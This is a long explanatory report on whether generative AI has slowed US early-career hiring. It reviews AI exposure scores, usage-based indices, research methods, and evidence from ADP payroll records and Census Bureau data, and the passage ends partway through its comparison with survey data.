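# Has AI slowed early-career hiring? The evidence, and how far early signals can be trusted

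## How would a slowdown in early-career hiring caused by AI be detected?

Generative AI is software that writes text, computer code and other material on request. It reached the general public on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue text and answer questions). Employers have traditionally given beginners many of the tasks that these systems do well, such as drafting documents, fixing simple code and answering routine customer questions. Economists therefore began to ask whether firms were hiring fewer beginners.

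In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as employment of that age group in less exposed occupations. They describe this gap without claiming that AI caused it. Interest rates, remote work and a general reluctance to hire also changed the job market in these years. Separating these influences requires tracking hires and departures, identifying which occupations are exposed to AI, and choosing comparisons and data carefully.

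### How a workforce shrinks without layoffs

The number of people in a job changes by the difference between hires and separations (people leaving for any reason, including dismissal). Suppose a group of firms employs 1,000 junior accountants. Each year 30% leave and the firms hire 300 new ones, so the total stays at 1,000. Then the firms cut hiring to 240 a year. They dismiss nobody, and the share who leave stays the same. After one year the group has 940 members (1,000 − 300 + 240), and after two it has 898 (940 − 282 + 240). The decline slows as the group shrinks, and the total levels off at 800, where the 30% who leave each year equal the 240 hired. Cutting hiring by one fifth eventually reduces employment by one fifth, without layoffs.

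The hiring rate can return to normal while firms are still hiring fewer beginners, because it is measured against the number employed. In the example, the firms hire 30 people per 100 employees at the start, 24 per 100 just after the cut, and 30 per 100 again once the group has shrunk to 800, though they still take on 60 fewer beginners a year than at the start. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, reports that the hiring rate for 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI had largely recovered by early 2025 because the number employed had fallen.

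Employment in young age groups is especially sensitive to hiring. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age band within four years, so employers must keep refilling it, and any hiring freeze shrinks it quickly, whatever its cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. A freeze unrelated to AI could therefore open an employment gap between exposed and less exposed young workers.

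Unemployment figures may not show a slowdown in early-career hiring at all. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic point out in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that the main US household survey lists no previous occupation for many people looking for a first job, and that a graduate who finds nothing may go back to school or stop looking. The unemployment rate among young workers in occupations exposed to AI can then stay flat while firms hire fewer of them, so detecting an early effect requires counting hires directly.

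### Scoring what AI could do

To compare exposed with less exposed jobs, researchers need to rank occupations. The most widely used ranking comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They could give three main answers:

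- E1: yes, with the language model alone.
- E2: yes, but only with additional software built on top of the model.
- E0: no.

Most later studies use a score called beta, which is the share of an occupation's tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three rated E1, four E2 and three E0, has a beta of 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5. Counting only E1 gives a lower bound of 0.3, and counting E2 in full gives an upper bound of 0.7. In practice, core tasks get double weight. If the three E1 tasks were minor and the other seven were core, beta would drop to 7/17, or about 0.41.

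Studies of employment usually rank occupations by this score and divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) describes exposure in terms of what AI is capable of doing. The score therefore doesn't show whether anyone has adopted AI or whether it replaces or helps the worker. An exposed occupation can even grow if AI makes its product cheaper and customers buy a lot more of it.

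The half weight on E2 is a judgement that strongly affects how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with other weights. At the usual half weight, 36.2 million Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5. That number falls to 5.5 million if software-dependent tasks count for nothing and rises to 74.1 million if they count in full. No data can settle which weight is right, because it depends on how much credit to give software that may not exist yet.

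Exposure scores also depend on the raters. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the two gave the same label to only about 66% of tasks. Few of the human raters knew the jobs they were rating. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models do the rating, gave them news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, and then adjusted the results to observed AI use. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* (2026) calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement.

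Still, the broad order of occupations is steadier than the individual scores. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found, for example, that nine language models all ranked storage labourers, a low-exposure group, between 71st and 77th out of 78. Mouchel and colleagues' index also ranks occupations much as the 2023 scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means the same order), but the correlation drops to 0.54 if only E1 tasks count. Using quintiles is therefore safer than using exact scores, though an occupation near a boundary can easily land in the wrong quintile.

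### Scores built from what people do with AI

The alternative is to look at actual use. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, to O\*NET tasks. This work became the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic updates regularly. The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and lets Claude complete it with little or no input, and as augmentation if the user asks Claude to check work, explain something or refine a draft together (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, 2026). This distinction is useful for studying hiring because only automation obviously threatens a job.

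Scores for what AI could do in a job often differ from scores for how much it is currently used there. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but that Claude was covering only 33% of it. Eloundou's raters had marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. They list legal limits, special software and the need for human checks among the possible reasons. Measured coverage was zero for about 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026) notes that several office occupations also rank high on what AI could do and low on current use.

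Low use in an occupation can simply mean that its workers are not on the platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, calculate that computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, while food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. After they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Usage scores are also better at capturing workers whom AI assists than those it has displaced, because when a firm replaces a clerk with software, no clerk is left to use a chatbot.

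Measured AI use also depends on which platform the data come from. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation in 77% of the traffic that businesses send to Claude through their own programs, compared with about half of the chats on its website. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which uses a different collection of chats, found that 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, where Handa and colleagues had estimated 4%. Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression ten times, changing only the platform data behind the score, and the estimated effect differed by a factor of 1.9. The sign of the effect also changed between consumer and business use of Claude, though the business estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

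Chandar (2025) defends the scores in *AI and Labor Markets*. The ratings from 2023 closely match how people later used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they also predict which occupations lost young workers, which random scores could not do. The match with Copilot is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about AI. The link to employment is weaker support, since the scores also pick out office work done by graduates, and anything else that hurt such work after 2022 would make them look accurate. The scores are also not all independent of each other. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure counts a task only if the 2023 ratings already classed it as feasible, so getting the same result with both is weaker confirmation than it seems.

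### Why beginners might feel it first

A 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old one have the same exposure score, so the score alone can't explain why AI would affect younger workers differently. The leading explanation is the kind of knowledge younger workers have.

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people find hard to put into words. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that workers have to acquire tacit knowledge by working beside more experienced colleagues. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Language models are trained mostly on written material, so they should replace the knowledge graduates have and make experienced workers' judgement more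 useful.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) models this. The codified knowledge available for a job is Z = E + M, where E is what the worker learned in school and M is what AI supplies. Output depends on Z and on knowledge gained from practice. Without AI, a graduate with E = 10 supplies all of Z. If AI adds M = 20, the graduate's schooling accounts for a third of Z, so an employer gains less by paying for it. The paper assumes that the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other, and under that assumption knowledge from practice becomes more valuable. The model concerns the pay that each skill commands, so it implies fewer junior hires only if starting salaries do not fall far enough to make beginners worth hiring.

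Testing the idea requires a measure of each kind of knowledge, and the available measures are rough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues approximate codified knowledge mainly by the formal education an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge by required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. This measure therefore makes it very hard to tell whether AI is replacing what schools teach or graduates are struggling for another reason.

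One objection is that experience may protect older workers only for a while. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats AI as the first automation technology that can acquire tacit knowledge, because it learns from examples instead of explicit rules. If that is right, the gap between young and old workers should narrow as the systems improve.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

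Suppose that in November 2022 there are 100 young insurance clerks, whose work AI can largely do, and 100 young plumbers, whose work it cannot. Three years later there are 92 clerks and 110 plumbers. The number of clerks has fallen by 8, while the number of plumbers has risen by 10. If the number of clerks would otherwise have risen by 10 too, the loss is 18 clerks. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. The gap can also be expressed as a kept-pace shortfall of 16%, since there are 92 clerks instead of the expected 110.

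The comparison depends on the assumption that, without AI, the number of clerks would have grown like the number of plumbers. An event study checks this by calculating the gap between the two groups for every year, not just the last. The table shows two invented histories that end with the same gap. Each figure is the number of clerks minus the number of plumbers, with both groups set to 100 in November 2022.

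| November of | Gap, history A | Gap, history B |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | +18 |
| 2020 | +1 | +12 |
| 2021 | −1 | +6 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | −5 | −6 |
| 2024 | −11 | −12 |
| 2025 | −18 | −18 |

In history A the two groups moved together until 2022 and then separated, as one would expect if AI was responsible. In history B the clerks had been losing six points a year since 2019 and continued at the same rate after ChatGPT's release, which is a pre-trend rather than an effect of ChatGPT. Researchers can test statistically whether the earlier gaps differ from zero, as Yin and Ogut do with survey data from 2015 on. Finding no significant difference is only mildly reassuring, because a real pre-trend can easily go undetected in noisy data.

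Even history A does not prove that AI slowed hiring. Insurers might have hired too many clerks during the pandemic boom of 2021 and stopped replacing them in 2023. Economists call such a factor a confounder, meaning that it differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Brookings lists pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as possible confounders. To check for confounders, researchers often look at older workers as well. If clerks in their forties kept pace with plumbers in their forties, a slump in insurance is a less convincing explanation, because it should have affected clerks of every age. A slump is still possible, though, because a firm in trouble often stops hiring before it lays anyone off, and a hiring freeze alone would reduce jobs for young workers.

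The comparison can also exaggerate the effect on hiring. If five people who would have become clerks train as plumbers instead, there are five fewer clerks and five more plumbers, so the gap between the two occupations widens by ten.

Most studies measure changes in hiring from November 2022 because ChatGPT's release that month gave the whole country access on a single known day, and no employer chose that day with junior hiring in mind. But firms did not change how they work overnight. A real effect should build up slowly as they adopt the technology, which makes it harder to distinguish from other slow changes. One such change is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT's release.

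A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounted subscriptions to randomly chosen firms and follow their hiring for months or years. Because the choice would be random, firms offered the discount should differ from the others in nothing else. Economists call isolating the effect of one cause in this way causal identification. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI achieves this only if the assumptions above hold.

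### Where the numbers come from

| Data | Speed | Detail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company records | Monthly, about two months behind | Age, job title, base pay, hires and departures | Only the company's clients |
| Government administrative records | Quarterly, several quarters behind | Age, industry, state, hires and departures | No occupation |
| Household surveys | Monthly or yearly | Age, occupation, education, people without jobs | Few people in narrow groups |
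| Job postings | Almost immediate | Tasks and seniority in the advertisement | An advertisement is not a hire |
| Online résumés | Fast, if people update them | Employers and job titles over a career | Only people who post them |

The Stanford study uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for firms with over 26 million US workers. It covers firms that used ADP throughout the study period, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The sample is large enough to track 22- to 25-year-olds in single occupations, and payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory. But larger firms and occupations exposed to AI are overrepresented. Job titles are missing from roughly 30% of records, though the researchers fill in some of them from the same worker's other months. If a graduate joins a start-up that doesn't use ADP instead of an ADP client, the data show only one fewer hire. ADP's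 records are also private, so other researchers cannot rerun the analysis.

Government administrative records are a natural check on payroll data and surveys. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) count jobs, hires and separations using records that match workers to employers, so they aren't limited to one company's clients or subject to survey response errors. But they record a worker's industry and state, not occupation. Researchers such as Tucker therefore have to give each industry a single AI exposure score, which puts a receptionist and a programmer at a software firm in the same group.

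The main household surveys, the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) and the yearly American Community Survey (ACS), are free to download and aim to represent the whole population. But they may include too few young workers in the most exposed occupations to detect a moderate fall in employment. If a survey includes 200 of these workers, chance alone will typically throw that count off by about 14, or 7%, and comparing two periods combines the errors of both. Studies of hiring also need data on job changes, which Massenkoff and McCrory warn are particularly hard to measure in surveys.

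Job postings are the fastest signal. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose 14.7%. Researchers can also use the text of each posting to score that job's tasks, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does, instead of using an occupation's average. But AI may be distorting this source. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that it leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them, which could hide a fall in hiring. Online résumés record jobs that people took, but they omit everyone without a public profile, and some studies that use them guess seniority from job titles because they lack workers' ages.

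Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data set would be complete, quickly available, and detailed on both age and occupation. No US source meets all of these criteria, so every study of AI and junior hiring falls short on at least one.

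## What do US payroll records show?

Payroll records are the best source in the table above for following young workers in single occupations month by month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first circulated their analysis of ADP's records in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026, with data through June 2026. They present six facts: total employment in AI-exposed occupations has not fallen, employment of young workers in them has lagged, the gap has grown, it comes from fewer hires, it is widest where people use AI to automate tasks, and base pay has barely changed.

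### The firms and workers in the sample

ADP gains and loses clients, and in the raw records a firm that switched to another payroll company would look like one that had dismissed everyone. The researchers therefore kept only firms with pay records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 (a balanced panel). They counted full-time employees under 70 at those firms. They also used a smaller panel of firms present since January 2018 to look further back.

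The main panel includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and long-lasting firms tend to grow faster than others. Employment in the panel rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in total US payroll employment. The panel also misses any young people hired by new firms. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers looked similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the panel. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, so leaving those firms out probably misses few junior jobs.

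Missing job titles, which affect about 30% of records, are a bigger problem because the researchers need a title to give a worker an exposure score. They fill the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next one to appear, and drop anyone still unmatched. With titles filled in this way, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell 12% by June 2026. It fell 8% with nothing filled in, and 7% when they used only earlier titles. The least exposed quintiles grew in all three versions, so the method changes the size of the fall but not the direction. One possible reason is that titles missing in 2022 can be filled from later months, but those missing in the final month cannot, so some recent hires would drop out of the count. That would lower the totals for less exposed jobs too, so it should distort the gap between the groups less than the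 fall itself.

ADP's staff match more than 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes. The researchers rank the occupations by AI exposure, using the beta scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and divide them into quintiles with about the same number of occupations in each. The version of the sample described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers 25,000 firms and 4.6 million workers. In this version, the least exposed quintile has 6.4% of employment, but the most exposed has 38.3%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of the sample, or some 340,000 people.

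### How a 19% shortfall fits with a 2% fall

Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment has fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

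Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. For every 100 people in this age group employed in November 2022, the number working in the two most exposed quintiles fell from 57 to about 51, while the number in the other three rose from 43 to about 47.

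The size of the shortfall in exposed jobs depends on how many young people took less exposed jobs instead. If everyone missing from exposed jobs did so, and both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the total would still have been 98, with 57%, or 56 people, in exposed jobs. The actual 51 would then be a shortfall of about 9%. If nobody switched, the shortfall is the full 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not estimate how many people switched, so the 19% is best read as the gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs.

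Older workers show no such gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations grew by about 10%, so these occupations were not shrinking for every age group.

The researchers also ran a regression on about 600 occupations, giving larger ones more weight. They compared the percentage change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 in each exposure quintile with the change in the least exposed quintile. For ages 22 to 25, the change was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap was 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and 1 point at 31 to 34, both too small to distinguish from zero, and close to zero for the groups over 35. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation halves the gap for the youngest group.

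The gap opens between the third and fourth exposure quintiles rather than widening steadily with exposure. Relative to the least exposed quintile, young employment was 4 points higher in the second quintile and 1 point lower in the third, neither a clear difference, but 14.5 points lower in the fourth. The largest occupations in the third quintile include nurses, shop assistants, lorry drivers and teachers. Those in the fourth are mostly managers, along with lawyers and financial analysts, and those in the fifth include customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. The break therefore roughly separates hands-on and face-to-face work from office work. AI could produce that pattern, but so could anything else that reduced office hiring.

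A further test compares exposure quintiles within the same firm in the same month, so a company's general troubles cannot create the gap. The resulting gaps are smaller. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 7% in the most exposed quintile and 11% in the fourth, relative to the least exposed. When the test includes only firms with more young workers, the decline in the most exposed quintile is no longer statistically significant, but the decline in the fourth still is. The test covers different firms, so its results are not directly comparable with the 18 points. But they suggest that part of the overall gap comes from differences between firms, because exposed young people more often worked at firms that were cutting back on young staff in general.

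Measured the same way, the shortfall also grew, from 15% in the data for July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A one-off shock that wore off would not have produced this increase, though some of the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations opened before ChatGPT's release.

### Fewer hires and steady pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were not employed the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. They divide each twelve-month total by the number employed a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and every level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, the hiring rates of the most and least exposed occupations diverged after 2022. Separation rates fell in both groups, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed one. If firms had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI,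 the separation rate in the most exposed occupations should have risen relative to other jobs.

When fewer people resign, a firm has fewer posts to refill, so it hires less. This alone cannot explain the decline, because a firm that replaces everyone who leaves stays the same size. Young people also leave the group by turning 26 or moving to an occupation in another quintile, but the researchers found no meaningful change in either flow. Hiring must therefore have fallen by more than departures did.

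The data on separations do not entirely rule out layoffs. Separations include both resignations and dismissals, so the total can fall while dismissals rise if far fewer people resign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Even if such layoffs are occurring, they could account for little of the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds.

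Pay has moved much less than employment. After adjusting for inflation, the researchers found little difference in base pay growth between exposed and less exposed jobs at any age. Average pay could mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so they looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but for older workers as well as young ones. Among young new hires, starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure.

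Weaker demand for a group of workers should normally lower their pay as well as their numbers. One explanation for pay not falling is that employers avoid cutting salaries in the short run and hire fewer people instead. That would meet the condition in *Practice Makes Perfect*, where AI reduces junior hiring only if starting pay does not fall far enough. Another is that AI raises pay where it takes over the simple parts of a job and lowers it where it takes over the expert parts. The data cannot show which explanation is right, partly because base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the highly paid occupations that are most exposed to AI.

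### Automating a task and assisting with it

To get closer to why young people's employment fell behind in jobs that AI could do, the researchers tested whether it matters how people use AI in those jobs. They used the Anthropic Economic Index's split between automation and augmentation to give each occupation three scores: the share of its conversations that automate a task, the share that assist the worker (which they call complementary use), and the total amount of use. They then regressed employment growth on all three scores together, so each coefficient shows the effect of one score with the other two held fixed.

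The table gives the change in employment growth, in percentage points, for an occupation that scores one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on the March 2025 release of the index.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

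The automation figures differ clearly from zero only for the two youngest groups. For complementary use, the figure for ages 41 to 49 differs clearly from zero, while the evidence of a difference is weaker for workers over 50. Releases of the index from September 2025 to April 2026 give similar results, with an automation figure of −8.4 for the youngest group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. If office work had slumped, employment among young people should have fallen wherever office workers use AI a lot, whether they delegate to it or work alongside it. Higher interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain the difference either. If AI is replacing beginners, the losses should be largest where people delegate whole tasks to it, and smaller among experienced workers.

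That reasoning is sound within limits, but the regression supports it less firmly than the table suggests. Its only explanatory variables are the three usage scores. It does not adjust for the share of graduates, and since that adjustment halves the main exposure estimate, it is unclear how much of the automation effect would remain.

The scores may also reflect differences between types of job. In the March 2025 data, occupations with the highest automation shares include accountants and receptionists, and those with the lowest include maintenance workers and nursing assistants. Chief executives, registered nurses and maintenance workers are among those with the highest complementary shares. Very few people in their early twenties are chief executives, and maintenance work is mostly manual. The comparison is therefore largely between clerical work and hands-on or senior work, which could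 have fared differently after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers got similar results after dropping the occupations with the least Claude use, which addresses the problem of scores based on very few conversations but not this one.

The classification is also somewhat unstable between releases. The March 2025 release lists supervisors of office staff as an example of high automation, while the later ones list them as an example of high complementary use. Some of this change may reflect real changes in how people work with AI, but the later releases also include traffic from businesses' own software.

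The usage data also come from more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when the gap had already opened. Suppose an insurance office stops hiring juniors for budget reasons, and the remaining staff start giving routine letters to Claude. Automation would then be high in an occupation where young employment had fallen, but the fall would have caused the automation. Scores from before 2023 would avoid this problem, but chatbots were not yet in general use, so nobody could record how people used them.

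Finally, the shrinking of the effect with age is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it may seem, because any hiring freeze harms the youngest workers most, as their age group depends on new recruits. But a general freeze would not explain a larger effect in occupations with more automation than in others with equal AI use. That difference is therefore evidence against an even slump across office work. It is much weaker evidence against a slump limited to routine clerical work and coding, where automation is also common.

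The other evidence on mechanism concerns codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge overlaps with education, as the previous section explained. The evidence on tacit knowledge is stronger, because older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on it, even after adjusting for the share of graduates.

### Occupations, regions and states

Software developers and customer service representatives are the best-known cases, and both are in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard shows large employment declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next age groups and growth among older developers. In customer service, employment fell noticeably among workers up to age 30 and grew among older workers. Employment trends for stock clerks, who are in the second least exposed quintile, differ little by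 age. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment grew fastest in the youngest group.

For a time after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for 22- to 25-year-old developers than for older ones, which would be surprising if employers simply wanted fewer young developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, or that fewer young people were available for the jobs. The pattern does not appear across the most exposed quintile as a whole.

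Employment trends also vary widely among individual occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60% in the least exposed. A decline is therefore more likely in a highly exposed occupation, but not certain.

In the quintile most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in all four US regions, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. Relative to the least exposed quintile, the fall was about 25 points in both the West and the Northeast. But in the Northeast, young employment also fell by 13 points in the middle quintile, where AI can do less of the work, so something besides AI exposure may have been holding back young workers there.

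ADP removes firms' names from the records, so the researchers could not identify which firms had adopted AI. They compared states instead, sorting them into four groups by Claude use, based on Anthropic's data and adjusted for the size of each state's labour force. Young employment in the most exposed quintile fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19%, and least in the states with the lightest.

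Larger declines in states with more Claude use are what one would expect if AI were the cause, but those states probably also have more technology and finance firms, whose hiring can fall for other reasons. And if the heaviest users live mostly in the West and the Northeast, the state comparison largely repeats the regional one.

Employment trends have been worse for young women than for young men. According to the lab's dashboard, 65% of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with about 50% of men. In the most exposed quintile, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022 and young men's by 2.5%. In the least exposed quintile, young women's employment has grown by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. The lab concludes that the AI-related part of the difference comes mostly from the jobs women hold, not from a larger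 effect on women within the same group of jobs.

### What the authors claim, and the monthly dashboard

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call these "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". They think AI may be playing a meaningful role, because the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked and is largest where AI use is mostly automation. They also give reasons for caution: the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the ADP estimates are larger than those from national surveys. Brynjolfsson also left the cause open when he told Fortune (2026) of the effect: "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

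In 2026, the Stanford lab and ADP Research launched the Canaries Dashboard, which repeats the study's main comparisons every month for firms with five years of continuous records. The five-year window moves forward with each update, so the set of firms changes slightly and the results may not match the paper's exactly. Between November 2022 and April 2026, young workers' employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, according to the lab's first research note.

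Single months are less informative. *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly bulletin by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher among workers of all ages in July 2026 than a year before, while employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all occupations was 1.3% lower. For June, it had reported a 0.2% fall in the highly exposed occupations. The change from −0.2% to +0.1% could be the start of a recovery or an ordinary fluctuation, and only later releases can show which. According to its notes, the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure and employment, not a causal link.

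ADP, which supplies the data, also supports the Stanford lab through its corporate affiliate programme and sponsors a separate research project there. It has the right to review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information, and it has no obvious stake in whether AI or interest rates turn out to be responsible. The limits on access to the data matter more. Anyone can download the lab's results for each occupation, and the researchers share their code on request, so outsiders can regroup the occupations with a different exposure score. However, they cannot check the selection of firms or the filled-in job titles without the private records.

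## Do US government records and surveys show the same decline?

ADP's records can't show whether young people missing from its clients' payrolls found work at other firms, but government records and household surveys can help. They support the finding that employers exposed to AI hired fewer beginners after 2022. But the national gap between exposed and less exposed young workers looks much smaller than in ADP's data, and unemployment has hardly responded.

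### Hires in the Census Bureau's job records

The QWI is the closest check on the ADP data. Because the QWI doesn't list workers' occupations, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* divides the economy into cells of one industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio, and ranks the cells by exposure to AI.

Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of cells fell by a regression-adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from fewer hires, though by early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, measured against the smaller number of young workers employed. Young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others. As in the ADP sample, pay changed much less than employment.

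Tucker finds that hiring of young workers fell abruptly at the time of ChatGPT's release, compared with older workers in the same industries. The drop appears both in the jobs that growing firms added and in the hires that replaced people who left. The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but its effect should build up gradually. Managers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else may have hit the same industries at the same time. Tucker also finds some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment.

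If the exposure of individual jobs were all that mattered, comparing industries should give a much smaller gap than comparing occupations, because industries mix exposed and less exposed jobs. Suppose exposed occupations make up 60% of young people's jobs in insurance and 20% in hotels. If employment in those occupations falls by 15% everywhere and other jobs hold steady, insurance loses 9% of its young workers and hotels lose 3%, a gap of only 6 points. For the gap to reach 12 points, employment in exposed occupations would have to fall by 30%. But Tucker's 12% is close to the 15% kept-pace shortfall in ADP's records for July 2025, around the same time.

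The two figures cover different ages and use different methods, so they need not match exactly. Their closeness still suggests either that exposed jobs shrank much more in white-collar industries than elsewhere, or that young people in every occupation lost ground in those industries. The QWI cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the second would fit the smaller gaps that ADP's records show within single firms.

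Tucker's comparison with older workers is some evidence against an industry-wide slump, and so is the fact that the pattern holds in most sectors. A few sectors dominate the most exposed quintile, but a collapse in technology hiring alone would not explain why higher exposure went with fewer young hires across most of the economy.

In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren track people by degree subject, which lets them include graduates who never find a job and so have no industry or occupation. They score each subject by averaging the exposure scores of the occupations its recent graduates usually enter, as recorded in the ACS. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

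The 13% drop in earnings and ADP's finding that pay barely moved can both be true, because ADP's figures describe what exposed jobs pay, while Orr and colleagues measure what people with certain degrees earn, whatever job they take. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, the graduate's earnings fall but starting salaries for programmers stay the same. As in other exposure studies, anything else that hurt the employers who normally recruit from those subjects would show up in the same way.

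### A national survey shows a much smaller gap

Unlike the QWI, the ACS records occupation, so it allows almost the same comparison as ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran it for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the ACS, it grew 2.2 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The interval includes zero, so the ACS data do not establish a gap. It is also far from 13.2, so sampling error in the ACS cannot explain why the two estimates differ.

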